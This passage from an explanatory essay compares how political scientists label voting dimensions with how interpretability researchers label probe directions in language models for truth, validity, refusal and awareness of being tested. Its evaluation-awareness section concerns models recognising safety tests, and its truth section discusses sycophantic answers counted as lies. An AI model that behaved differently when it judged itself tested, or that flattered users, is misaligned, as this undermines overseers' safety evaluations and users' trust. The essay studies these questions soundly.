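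This procedure worked well when the parties had the same average position on every issue. One dimension then fitted the simulated votes as well as it fits the real Senate's only when there were one to three true issues. It stopped working once the parties separated. At a distance of about 3, the fit statistics were already in the real Senate's range, whether the members had one issue or fifteen. Aldrich and colleagues match a distance of 3 or 4 to the Senate of 1959–61, perhaps the least polarized since the Second World War, so this much separation isn't extreme.

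### Why fifteen issues look like one

Some arithmetic on the set-up explains the result. Treat the parties as equal in size, and let k be the number of issues that divide them. Within each party, the variance is 1 in every direction. Along the line that joins the two party averages, the gap between the parties adds kD²/4, so the variance there is 1 + kD²/4. It remains 1 in each of the other p − 1 directions at right angles to that line. The share of all the variance that lies along the line is therefore

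(1 + kD²/4) / (p + kD²/4).

For a legislature with fifteen issues, this gives:

| Distance between party averages | One issue divides the parties | Four issues divide the parties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 19% | 42% |
| 7 | 49% | 78% |

Members of the same party still disagree about all fifteen issues just as much as before, but the gap between the parties is now so large that all other disagreement makes up a small share of the total variance. Share of variance differs from APRE, which counts votes, but the two move together here. The middle column is also consistent with an odd result in the simulations, where one dimension did noticeably worse when only one issue divided the parties.

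Separation between the parties also creates correlations between issues that are unrelated within each party. If the party averages are D apart on two such issues, the correlation between them across the whole chamber is (D²/4)/(1 + D²/4), which is 0.69 when D is 3 and 0.80 when D is 4. A researcher who saw only the chamber-wide correlation might conclude that members derive both positions from a single philosophy.

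The estimated line therefore reflects whatever the parties disagree about. If they divide over economics, "liberal–conservative" will mostly mean economics, and if they later divide over abortion as well, it will mean a mixture of the two. Aldrich and colleagues even say that what people call liberal and conservative "may be whatever divides the parties and nothing more".

### One party at a time

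Aldrich and colleagues analysed each party's votes separately, which removes the gap between the parties that causes the trouble. In their simulations, the fit statistics then barely changed as the parties moved apart, and one dimension looked sufficient only when there really were few issues. The only bias they found was a slight undercount in a highly polarized legislature, where the within-party analysis pointed to about three issues when there were four.

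Aldrich and colleagues then did the same for the real Senate from 1945 to 2010. When all senators are analyzed together, one dimension has explained more and more of the voting record since the 1960s. Within each party, this trend hardly appears, and recent decades may even need slightly more dimensions than earlier ones. The real record looked more like simulations with five issues and growing polarization than simulations with one issue, though they acknowledge that this comparison isn't a formal test.

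A within-party analysis drops many roll calls, because a vote on which the party is unanimous shows no differences among its members. The whole Senate was analysed again using only the roll calls kept in the within-party analyses, to check whether dropping the others explained the result. The results were nearly identical to those of the first whole-Senate analysis.

The larger weakness is that the simulated votes came up at random, whereas real party leaders choose what reaches the floor. *Polarization is an output of our process* (Wallach and Wallner, 2018) argues that leaders keep back bills that would split their own side. Its examples include two bills on bank bailouts that never left committee, one sponsored by Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican David Vitter, the other by Democrat Sherrod Brown and Vitter. Cory Booker and Mike Lee, whose NOMINATE scores are −0.498 and 0.861, worked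 together on bills about criminal sentencing, medical marijuana and farm policy, none of which got a vote. Reanalyzing roll calls cannot reveal agreements or disagreements on matters that never came to a vote.

Some divisions within a party show up in floor votes without much affecting the usual measures. In 2015, 25 House Republicans voted against John Boehner, their party's candidate for Speaker. Ramey (2026), in *Measuring party loyalty*, reports that 23 of them had party unity scores at least as high as those of the members who supported Boehner.

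### A left–right line from outside the votes

Brazil has many parties, and they join and leave the coalitions through which presidents govern. This gives researchers another way to separate ideology from other influences. Zucco (2009), in *Ideology or What?*, found that Brazilian legislators' votes depart from their ideology in ways that suggest presidents influence them through local spending and cabinet posts.

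If the votes reflect both ideology and the president's favours, the votes alone can't show which dimension is which. Zucco and Lauderdale (2011), in *Distinguishing between influences on Brazilian legislative behavior*, therefore used an anonymous survey of legislators to place the parties from left to right. They used these placements to fix one dimension of an ideal-point model, so that a second dimension could capture voting patterns the placements did not explain. They applied the model to eight periods covering more than twenty years.

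The second dimension separated the government from the opposition. When a party entered or left the governing coalition, its members' positions shifted on this dimension. A party is unlikely to change its ideology just as it joins a government, so the timing is good evidence that the dimension measures something else. Zucco and Lauderdale found that this dimension had recently become far more important than left and right in explaining votes. They conjecture that the division between government and opposition comes from the president's control over politically valuable resources.

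A researcher who fitted a single line to the later votes and called it "left–right" would probably have mislabeled it, however well it fitted the votes.

The method needs an outside measure that is free of the influence researchers want to separate out. An anonymous survey helps, because legislators gain nothing from the president by placing a party further left in it. The survey located parties rather than individuals, so it can't show where a legislator stands relative to colleagues in the same party. It would also be less useful in the United States, where almost every liberal legislator is a Democrat and almost every conservative one a Republican. Brazil's parties move in and out of government while their ideology stays roughly the same, which lets researchers distinguish ideology from membership in the government.

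### The case for the usual label

McCarty accepts many of the criticisms of DW-NOMINATE but argues that critics overstate their practical importance, and that researchers can avoid nearly all of the problems by using the scores properly. One way is to stop relying on the first dimension for every question. For each roll call, DW-NOMINATE estimates how far apart the yea and nay outcomes are on each of its two dimensions. Call these distances d₁ and d₂, and let w be the weight of the second dimension. The position that matters on that roll call, for a member at (x₁, x₂), is

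(d₁x₁ + w·d₂x₂) / √(d₁² + w²d₂²).

If a vote depends only on the second dimension, d₁ is 0 and the formula gives x₂ or −x₂. Researchers who follow this advice won't mistake a vote about region or race for one about economics by looking only at x₁. But the formula can't divide the first dimension into party and ideological parts. McCarty's earlier point about disagreements among Republicans is better evidence for that distinction, because party membership can't explain those disagreements.

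The positions of party leaders also count against the crudest version of the party reading, in which an extreme score means obedience to the leadership. If that were right, the leaders themselves should have extreme scores. In the 2015–2016 Congress, the Republican leaders Mitch McConnell and Paul Ryan scored 0.404 and 0.555, and many of their Republican colleagues were further right. Wallach and Wallner, who reject the ideological reading, concede this. They think members with extreme scores are often satisfying their party's most committed activists. That account is more plausible, but much harder to distinguish from conservatism.

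Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, challenge the idea that there are many hidden dimensions to find. Adding a dimension to a model always improves its fit to the existing data at least a little, even when the dimension captures only noise, so they hid a random 10% of individual votes, fitted the model to the rest, and checked its predictions for the hidden ones. They could not hide whole roll calls or legislators, because the model has to estimate parameters for each.

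They tried models with up to 25 dimensions on 645 roll calls from the Senate of 2005–07, and none was significantly better than a one-dimensional model. In a 2012 survey that asked 2,054 Americans 28 policy questions, adding more dimensions after the first made accuracy worse. This doesn't seem to be a limitation of the models, since other researchers found that similar models of Netflix film ratings could have 30 or 60 dimensions before overfitting did any harm.

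Marble and Tyler asked a different question from Aldrich and colleagues, though their results appear to conflict. Marble and Tyler analyzed both parties together. In the simulated legislatures, extra dimensions added almost nothing when polarized parties were pooled, even with fifteen issues. Both sides would therefore expect a one-dimensional result for the whole Senate. However, Aldrich and colleagues judged their within-party models on the same votes they had used to fit them, so some of the extra dimensions they found may be noise. They considered whether party supplies all the structure and the rest is random, but argued that senators' positions stay quite consistent over time even within a party. Hiding some of the votes in one party's record and predicting them would test both arguments.

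Marble and Tyler did something close to this with the survey. They fitted the model to everyone together and then to subgroups separately. The results were similar for most groups, but for Republicans and conservatives, knowing people's ideal points improved predictions more in the combined analysis. Marble and Tyler infer that Republicans and conservatives differ sharply from everyone else but not much from one another. So part of the combined model's success in predicting Republicans' answers came from distinguishing Republicans from other people.

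Their strongest evidence for ideology comes from an anonymous survey of 225 state legislators. A one-dimensional model correctly predicted about 83% of the answers hidden from it, over 20 percentage points more than a model that made the same prediction for every legislator. Adding dimensions made the predictions worse. Party leaders couldn't punish anyone for these answers, so discipline can't fully explain the pattern. Legislators might still have absorbed their party's positions as a package, and the analysis again pooled the parties.

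A package of party positions counts as an ideology under the definition Marble and Tyler take from Philip Converse, who in 1964 described "constraint" as success in predicting a person's other attitudes from one that is already known. McCarty uses the term "ideo-lite" and contrasts it with the ideologies of a theory seminar. According to The Bulwark's *The Mismeasure of Ideology*, even under this defence of DW-NOMINATE, the scores measure something only a bit like what people usually mean by ideology. Marble and Tyler don't insist on the word either, and say their ideal points may combine ideological, partisan and constituency motives.

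A definition this minimal resolves much of the dispute with Lee, but it also leaves out much of what readers take the label to mean. "Votes with the people who favour lower taxes" is a weaker description of a senator than "believes in small government". The evidence for one dimension supports the weaker description well, but the stronger one needs evidence from outside the votes or from within a party.

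### Checking within groups

The same problem can arise in any data that contain two very different groups. If the groups differ on several concepts, the direction that separates them will correlate with all of those concepts, and a researcher can name it after any one of them and find support in the pooled data. This is how a detector of party alone could match the best ideology probe in the earlier calculation.

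A within-group check removes the difference between parties by testing the score separately inside each one. Suppose two parties of equal size have true ideological averages 4 within-party standard deviations apart. One measure records each member's true ideology plus random noise with the same variance as ideology within a party. Its correlation with true ideology is √(5/6), or 0.91, across both parties and √(1/2), or 0.71, within each. A second measure records only the member's party. Its correlation with true ideology is 2/√5, or 0.89, across both parties, but it provides no information about differences in ideology within a party.

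The pooled correlations of 0.91 and 0.89 are too close to favor either measure, but the within-party results clearly separate them. Even the measure that does track ideology drops from 0.91 to 0.71 within parties, because its noise matters more when the true differences are smaller. Some drop within groups is therefore normal. The label becomes doubtful when the correlation falls to about zero, or when a rival concept fits better within the groups.

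Analyzing each party separately discards the difference between the parties, some of which may be ideological, since Democrats can also be more liberal than Republicans. Scores from the two analyses also aren't on a common scale, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, so they can't be used to measure how far apart a Democrat and a Republican are. The within-party results are best read alongside the pooled score, as a test of whether its label is right.

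A direction computed from two contrasting sets of prompts has the same weakness as a line between two parties. Suppose a model's activations are a sum of attributes, each with its own vector: a = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + …, where s₁ is how strongly the first attribute is present and u₁ is its vector. Subtracting the average for one set from the average for the other gives v = g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + …, where each g is the gap between the two sets in that attribute's average. If the prompts in one set are more harmful, longer and more often phrased as commands, the direction contains all three attributes in proportion to their gaps. Collecting more prompts of the same sort reduces the random error in the averages but doesn't remove the gaps, and new test prompts from the same sources will have the same gaps. Scoring prompts within a single set is the equivalent of analysing one party at a time. If longer prompts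 score higher than shorter ones among prompts that are all harmless, the direction reflects length, or something correlated with it, even though its label is "harm".

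## Do directions called truth, refusal or test awareness measure those things?

To test whether a "truth" direction measures something else, researchers need inputs on which truth and the other thing differ. Interpretability researchers have built such inputs for directions labeled truth, logical validity, refusal and awareness of being tested. The "truth" label is accurate for a wide range of statements, though not all. The usual probe for test awareness mostly detected the layout of exam questions.

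### What a control task rules out

Most probing papers guard against a simpler mistake, in which the probe memorises its training labels and the activations contribute little. The standard guard is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced for probes of grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word got which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

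A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network correctly predicted 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. High accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence about what ELMo represents when the probe can learn almost any tags.

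*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes an assumption behind the subtraction, that high accuracy on random tags means the probe itself learned a lot. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, even though the paper's other tests suggested that this kind of probe learns little by itself. If the activations already identify the word, a probe may not need much capacity of its own to match the word to its random tag. Low selectivity therefore doesn't always mean that the probe learned the task itself.

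A more serious limit is that a probe can have high selectivity even when its label is wrong. A "truth" probe that actually detects commonly repeated statements, as in the earlier example, does well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Shuffling the DW-NOMINATE scores had the same weakness, since a party detector would also have failed on the shuffled scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, which goes too far whenever something else coincides with the target.

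A control can instead test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels only among vectors at the same position. After this shuffle, only position still predicts success, so a probe that detected nothing else would score the same on real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes at the layers of interest scored higher on the real labels, with an average gain in AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. This control is the same kind of within-group check as the one in the study of Congress, except that the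 groups are positions rather than parties.

### Looking for truth without labels

Truth labels record what annotators believe, which may be wrong or differ from what the model has learned. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore tried to find a truth direction without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". They subtract the average activations of all "yes" texts from those of each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts, so that the last word no longer separates the two groups.

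A probe then converts each activation vector into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Call the numbers p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text. Training looks for the probe that makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared difference is zero when p⁺ and p⁻ sum to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the minimum term adds a penalty unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Like an ideal-point model, the loss does not determine which end gets which label, so Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and kept the more accurate one.

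Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted to balance the two options, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes fitted with labels reached 83.7%. (The averages leave out a sixth model, which had trained on most of the datasets.) The direction was not just a copy of what the model was about to output. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompts, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

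Burns and colleagues argued that few other features of a model would satisfy these consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. Any way of sorting the questions into two piles gives such a property, h, which is 1 for one pile and 0 for the other. If a probe has p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the difference p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) is h − h = 0. The minimum of p⁺ and p⁻ is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. For example, a probe that answered "yes" to every question with an even number of words and "no" to the rest would have no loss.

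The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one, the prompts asked whether a film review was positive, and a random half ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%. Principal components analysis and a standard clustering method separated the prompts by their last word instead, and contrast-consistent search did so perfectly from many of its 50 random starting points.

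In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even the label "Alice's opinion" is uncertain, because a direction that registered whether the prompt's two uses of "positive" or "negative" matched would give the same results. Probes fitted with labels still worked in all their experiments, so information about the right answer was present. The unsupervised methods found whatever was most prominent, much as the main dimension of a roll-call record reflects whatever divides the chamber.

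Accuracy has improved since then. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that its algorithm can match or exceed human supervision on a variety of tasks. But high accuracy doesn't show what the answers represent, since Alice could be right most of the time. Farquhar and colleagues expect this difficulty to persist, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human text.

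### Truth and the word "not"

A different risk with probes fitted to labelled statements is that the statements are too similar. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear truth probes carried over between topics and sentence structures. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some earlier truth classifiers failed on statements containing "not". In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler suggested that this happens because there are two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one whose relation to truth reverses when a statement is negated.

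Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let q be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The truth-related part of the activations is then

τ·t_G + τ·q·t_P,

where t_G is the general direction and t_P the one that depends on negation. Suppose a probe's dot product with t_G is 1 and with t_P is 4. Changing an affirmative statement from false to true raises its score, because 1 + 4 is positive. For a negated statement the corresponding sum is 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe ranks false statements above true ones.

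For statements about where cities are, t_P might just measure whether the city is paired with its own country. The product τ·q is 1 for both "Paris is in France" (τ = 1, q = 1) and "Paris is not in France" (τ = −1, q = −1), and −1 for both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". A correct pairing coincides with truth as long as no statement is negated.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that whether a truth direction measures truth depends on the layer. They trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that detected only whether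 the city and country matched would give the same results. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled negation well.

At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G accounted for more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a temporary stage in the model's processing. "Truth" would be the wrong label for a probe from layer 7 but a much better one for a probe trained on the same statements at layer 25.

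### How far truth probes carry over

Another result, besides the middle-layer one, also supports the label. At layer 25, probes trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, which share hardly any words with the sums. It's hard to think of a superficial property that would explain this transfer.

Counting gave different results. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, so the activations contain some linear information about whether the statements are true. But a probe trained on two-city versions scored 0.57 on the five-city lists. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic stayed below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. Statements that require more computation are also longer, so difficulty may not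 fully explain the low scores.

Adding a question such as "Is the following correct?" changed the direction too. The cosine of two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Directions from probes trained with and without the question had low cosines in the early and middle layers, and for simple facts they became almost perpendicular. A truth direction measured under one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to truth under another. The question seems, however, to make the directions for different kinds of truth more similar, since with the question added, probes trained on one-step sums classified the statements about cities perfectly.

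These experiments used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and some of the limits may come from the models themselves. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes this hypothesis for negation and tests it on Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. According to Poulis and colleagues, that work found strong transfer across simple logical changes and weaker transfer to harder question sets. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truthfulness representations degrade under superficial changes in presentation, across several probing methods and model families.

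*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test so far. It uses five kinds of statement, which are true or false by definition, empirically, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as descriptions of ethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four. This is good evidence for a fairly broad concept of truth, since the statements range from "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" to "Water boils at 100°C at sea level".

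The probes failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contains sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, asked them again with a short biography of an expert user who favours a particular answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the user's choice. They count each switch as a lie, but the model might have been persuaded, in which case a truth probe should not flag the answer.

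In the other dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements, and true ones count as lies. Because the labels are reversed, a perfect detector of literal truth would score close to 0, while a perfect detector of meeting the user's expectations would score close to 1. A score near 0.55 fits neither kind of detector.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on narrower data miss it. But the probe could also be combining unrelated attributes. If one attribute tracks truth in factual statements and another tracks it in sycophantic answers, adding their directions gives a probe that works on both without measuring a common concept. Ying and colleagues suggest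 that the general directions may be sums of narrower ones. Performance on a kind of lie left out of the training would be better evidence, and they warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds.

Training a model for conversation also changed the result. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. So a label checked on one version of a model may not fit the next version.

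Ying and colleagues' comparison of directions is useful for judging the other labels too. Across pairs of datasets, the ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variance in how well they transferred. A different measure explained 98%:

w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between the scores. Campbell and Fiske used the same statistic to compare psychological tests. An ordinary cosine also depends on components along which the activations barely vary, which hardly affect the scores, so a low cosine between two directions is weak evidence that they measure different things.

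### Valid or merely believable?

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, assuming that there are canines, although its conclusion is false. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, confusing validity with plausibility. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the same confusion inside language models.

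They built 1,280 two-premise arguments from ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had plausible conclusions, which they defined as conclusions that are true in the real world. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged validity with these accuracies:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0% | 60.9% |
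| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Accuracy on valid arguments was 39.1 points higher when the conclusion was plausible, and accuracy on invalid arguments was 30.5 points higher when it was implausible. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the average of these two differences the content effect. It was 0.348, on a scale where 1 means that answers depend only on plausibility. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

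The validity direction is the average activation for arguments the model called valid minus the average for those it called invalid. The plausibility direction is the average for single statements it called true minus the average for those it called false. In the two main models, the cosine between these directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. There were also two comparison directions, one for harmlessness and one for whether one term is a broader category than another. Their cosines with validity were between 0.10 and 0.13 for one and between −0.12 and −0.17 for the other.

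The way the arguments are grouped can't explain most of this overlap. The groups depend on the model's answers, including its mistakes. If the four groups in the table are equally large, 68% of the arguments that the model called valid have plausible conclusions, against 33% of those it called invalid, so subtracting the averages automatically puts some plausibility into the "validity" direction. But with step-by-step reasoning, the figures are 55% and 45% (51% and 49% for Qwen3-14B), and the overlap is just as high.

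The choice of answer words is harder to rule out as an explanation. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activations just before the model gave its answer, and the directions could control that answer only in late layers. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, so the component their directions share might represent approval of a statement. The two comparison concepts don't test for that, because their answer words, the names for broader and narrower categories, are neutral.

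The component shared by the validity and plausibility directions, whatever it is, predicts errors. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a cosine 0.1 higher between the two directions was associated with a content effect about 0.056 higher, after controlling for the model and for step-by-step reasoning (p = 0.017). Steering along plausibility directions also changed judgements of validity. Calling the direction "validity" therefore leaves out something important about how these models reach their judgements. The confusion may be in the model rather than the measurement, in which case a cleaner training set for the probe would not remove it.

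### Refusing a request and recognising harm

Researchers usually compute a "refusal" direction from harmful and harmless prompts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, uses 450 of each and subtracts one average from the other. A chat model normally refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so these data give no reason to call the direction "refusal" rather than "harmfulness".

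Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by examining a model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. They first located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster the activations for the mistakes were closer to.

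The answer depended on where in the prompt they took the activations. Harmful requests that the model answered tended to lie near other harmful requests at the last word fragment of the request, but near accepted requests at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request. Harmless requests that the model refused lay near other harmless requests at the first position and near other refused requests at the second. Many of these harmless requests probably contain alarming words, so this is a fairly demanding test. The label "harmfulness" passed it at the first position, and "refusal" passed it at the second.

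Zhao and colleagues also report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. This is weaker evidence than the clusters, because an ordinary cosine can miss real overlap and the direction for the same concept may differ between two places in a prompt. Their steering experiments also separate the two concepts. The distinction has a practical use too. On harmful requests that relied on persuasion, a detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content.

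*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the result to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with a cosine of 0.16. On the harmfulness direction, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were 5.01 standard deviations apart, so their scores hardly overlapped. But a label checked on one model needs to be checked again on another, because what refusal depends on varied among the four models the paper compares. It was harmfulness in two models, moral content more broadly in one, and unclear from the evidence in the fourth.

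The label "refusal" may also cover several directions rather than one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, with several pairs almost perpendicular. The cosines would be 0.5 if each direction were the sum of a shared part and an equally long part of its own, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. The paper's analysis with sparse autoencoders also suggests a shared core plus features specific to each kind. Some of the specific part may reflect subject matter, since requests that a model refuses for different reasons tend to be about different things.

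*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) starts with the behaviour and looks for directions that affect it. In every model tested, it identifies regions of activation space with up to five dimensions in which all directions affect refusal. Two researchers could therefore each find a direction that deserves to be called a refusal direction, and the two directions could be perpendicular.

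### Recognising a test or recognising an exam paper

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. Several researchers have therefore trained probes for "evaluation awareness", the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Jord Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2025 that such probes carry over to new datasets. But the probes may be detecting layout, because test prompts usually come from benchmarks, which have a standard layout that the chats used as ordinary prompts lack.

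In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied purpose and layout separately. The exam questions came from three well-known benchmarks, and the ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. A language model rewrote some ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For tests without a benchmark layout, Devbunova used opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing dialogue reasoning. Before training, she matched the lengths of the exam questions and ordinary requests, with 1,076 of each.

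The usual kind of probe trains only on benchmark questions and ordinary chats. A "paired" probe trains on all four groups, so that layout no longer predicts the label. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they classified these shares of prompts as tests:

| Prompts | Usual probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
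| Ordinary use, benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Among prompts with the same layout, the usual probe barely separated tests from ordinary use. Its accuracy averaged over the four groups was about 51%. Rewriting the ordinary requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than style, and "benchmark layout" would be a much better name for this direction.

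The paired probe did far better, and Devbunova concludes that it learned the context. But both groups of ordinary prompts come from ShareGPT and none of the tests do, so a probe that recognised ShareGPT's subject matter could produce the same column of results. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue may also contain nothing that identifies it as part of a test.

Devbunova applied both probes to prompts from two new sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which are collections of harmful requests for testing safety. Neither probe classified any prompt as a test. This is evidence against using the probes as general detectors of safety tests, but less clear evidence against the label, since a harmful request from a benchmark can look just like one from a real user.

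In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's prompts to measure how well open models could say whether a prompt was a test. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts and 0.508 when layout and purpose varied separately. The best of 32 runs reached only 0.622. The models' explicit judgements thus had much the same weakness as the usual probe.

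Probes on activations did better in another experiment by Nayan and colleagues, who trained a probe on questions about whether a model is under its developer's oversight and then paraphrased the test questions. Gemma's own accuracy fell from 0.575 to 0.338, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, so the probe doesn't depend on exact wording. However, a paraphrase keeps the subject of a question. If the test-like questions were about different subjects from the others, a probe that detected only subject matter would do just as well.

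They also checked whether six measures of evaluation awareness agree across models. In the only significant correlation of the 15, models that were better at recognising tests from transcripts were less easily swayed by the framing of harmful requests (ρ = −0.79). Recognition from transcripts did not correlate significantly with recognition when layout was controlled (−0.18) or with the strength of the signal that probes found (−0.11). With 32 to 36 models in each comparison, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.34 to reach significance, so the comparisons could have missed moderate relationships. Even so, measures of a single trait should agree better than these do.

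## What if the same behaviour has opposite causes?

A socialist may vote against a spending bill because it spends too little, and a free-market conservative may vote against it because it spends too much. The record shows only that both voted nay. Standard ideal-point models treat identical votes as evidence of similar positions, so each such vote tends to move the two legislators' estimated positions closer together.

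The problem comes from an assumption called monotonicity. In the model of Clinton and colleagues, the probability of a yea is Φ(βx − α), which rises steadily from left to right if β is positive and falls steadily if β is negative, so it can't be high in the middle and low at both ends. Take a bill that would move policy from 0 to −1, where negative numbers are to the left. A legislator at −3 is two units from the bill and three from current policy, so the model predicts a yea. If this legislator votes nay, the model can fit the vote either as chance or by placing the legislator to the right of −0.5, the halfway point. One such vote may pass as chance, but the more there are, the more a move to the right improves the fit.

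### Left-wing rebels at Westminster

The assumption fails badly in the British House of Commons. *UK OC OK?* (Spirling and McLean, 2006) applied Optimal Classification, which orders legislators to misclassify as few votes as possible, and got misleading rank orders. In Tony Blair's first parliament (1997–2001), it ranked Giles Radice, a Blair loyalist, as the most left-wing Labour MP and Bernie Grant as the most right-wing. As Cowley explains in *The Professor Will See You Now*, Labour's left-wing rebels and the Conservatives often voted together against the government, but "for very different reasons".

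*Identifying Intra-Party Voting Blocs in the UK House of Commons* (Spirling and Quinn, 2009) shows the same failure for five MPs in that parliament. The rows below list them from most left-wing to most right-wing, as people who know British politics would order them. In every column, a lower number should mean further left.

| MP | Optimal Classification (rank) | NOMINATE | Clinton and colleagues' model |
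|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Corbyn, Labour rebel | 419 | −0.56 | −0.12 |
| Dennis Skinner, Labour rebel | 399 | −0.60 | −0.13 |
| John Prescott, deputy leader of the government | 304 | −0.85 | −0.14 |
| Giles Radice, Labour loyalist | 8.5 | −0.90 | −0.14 |
| William Hague, Conservative leader | 535.5 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

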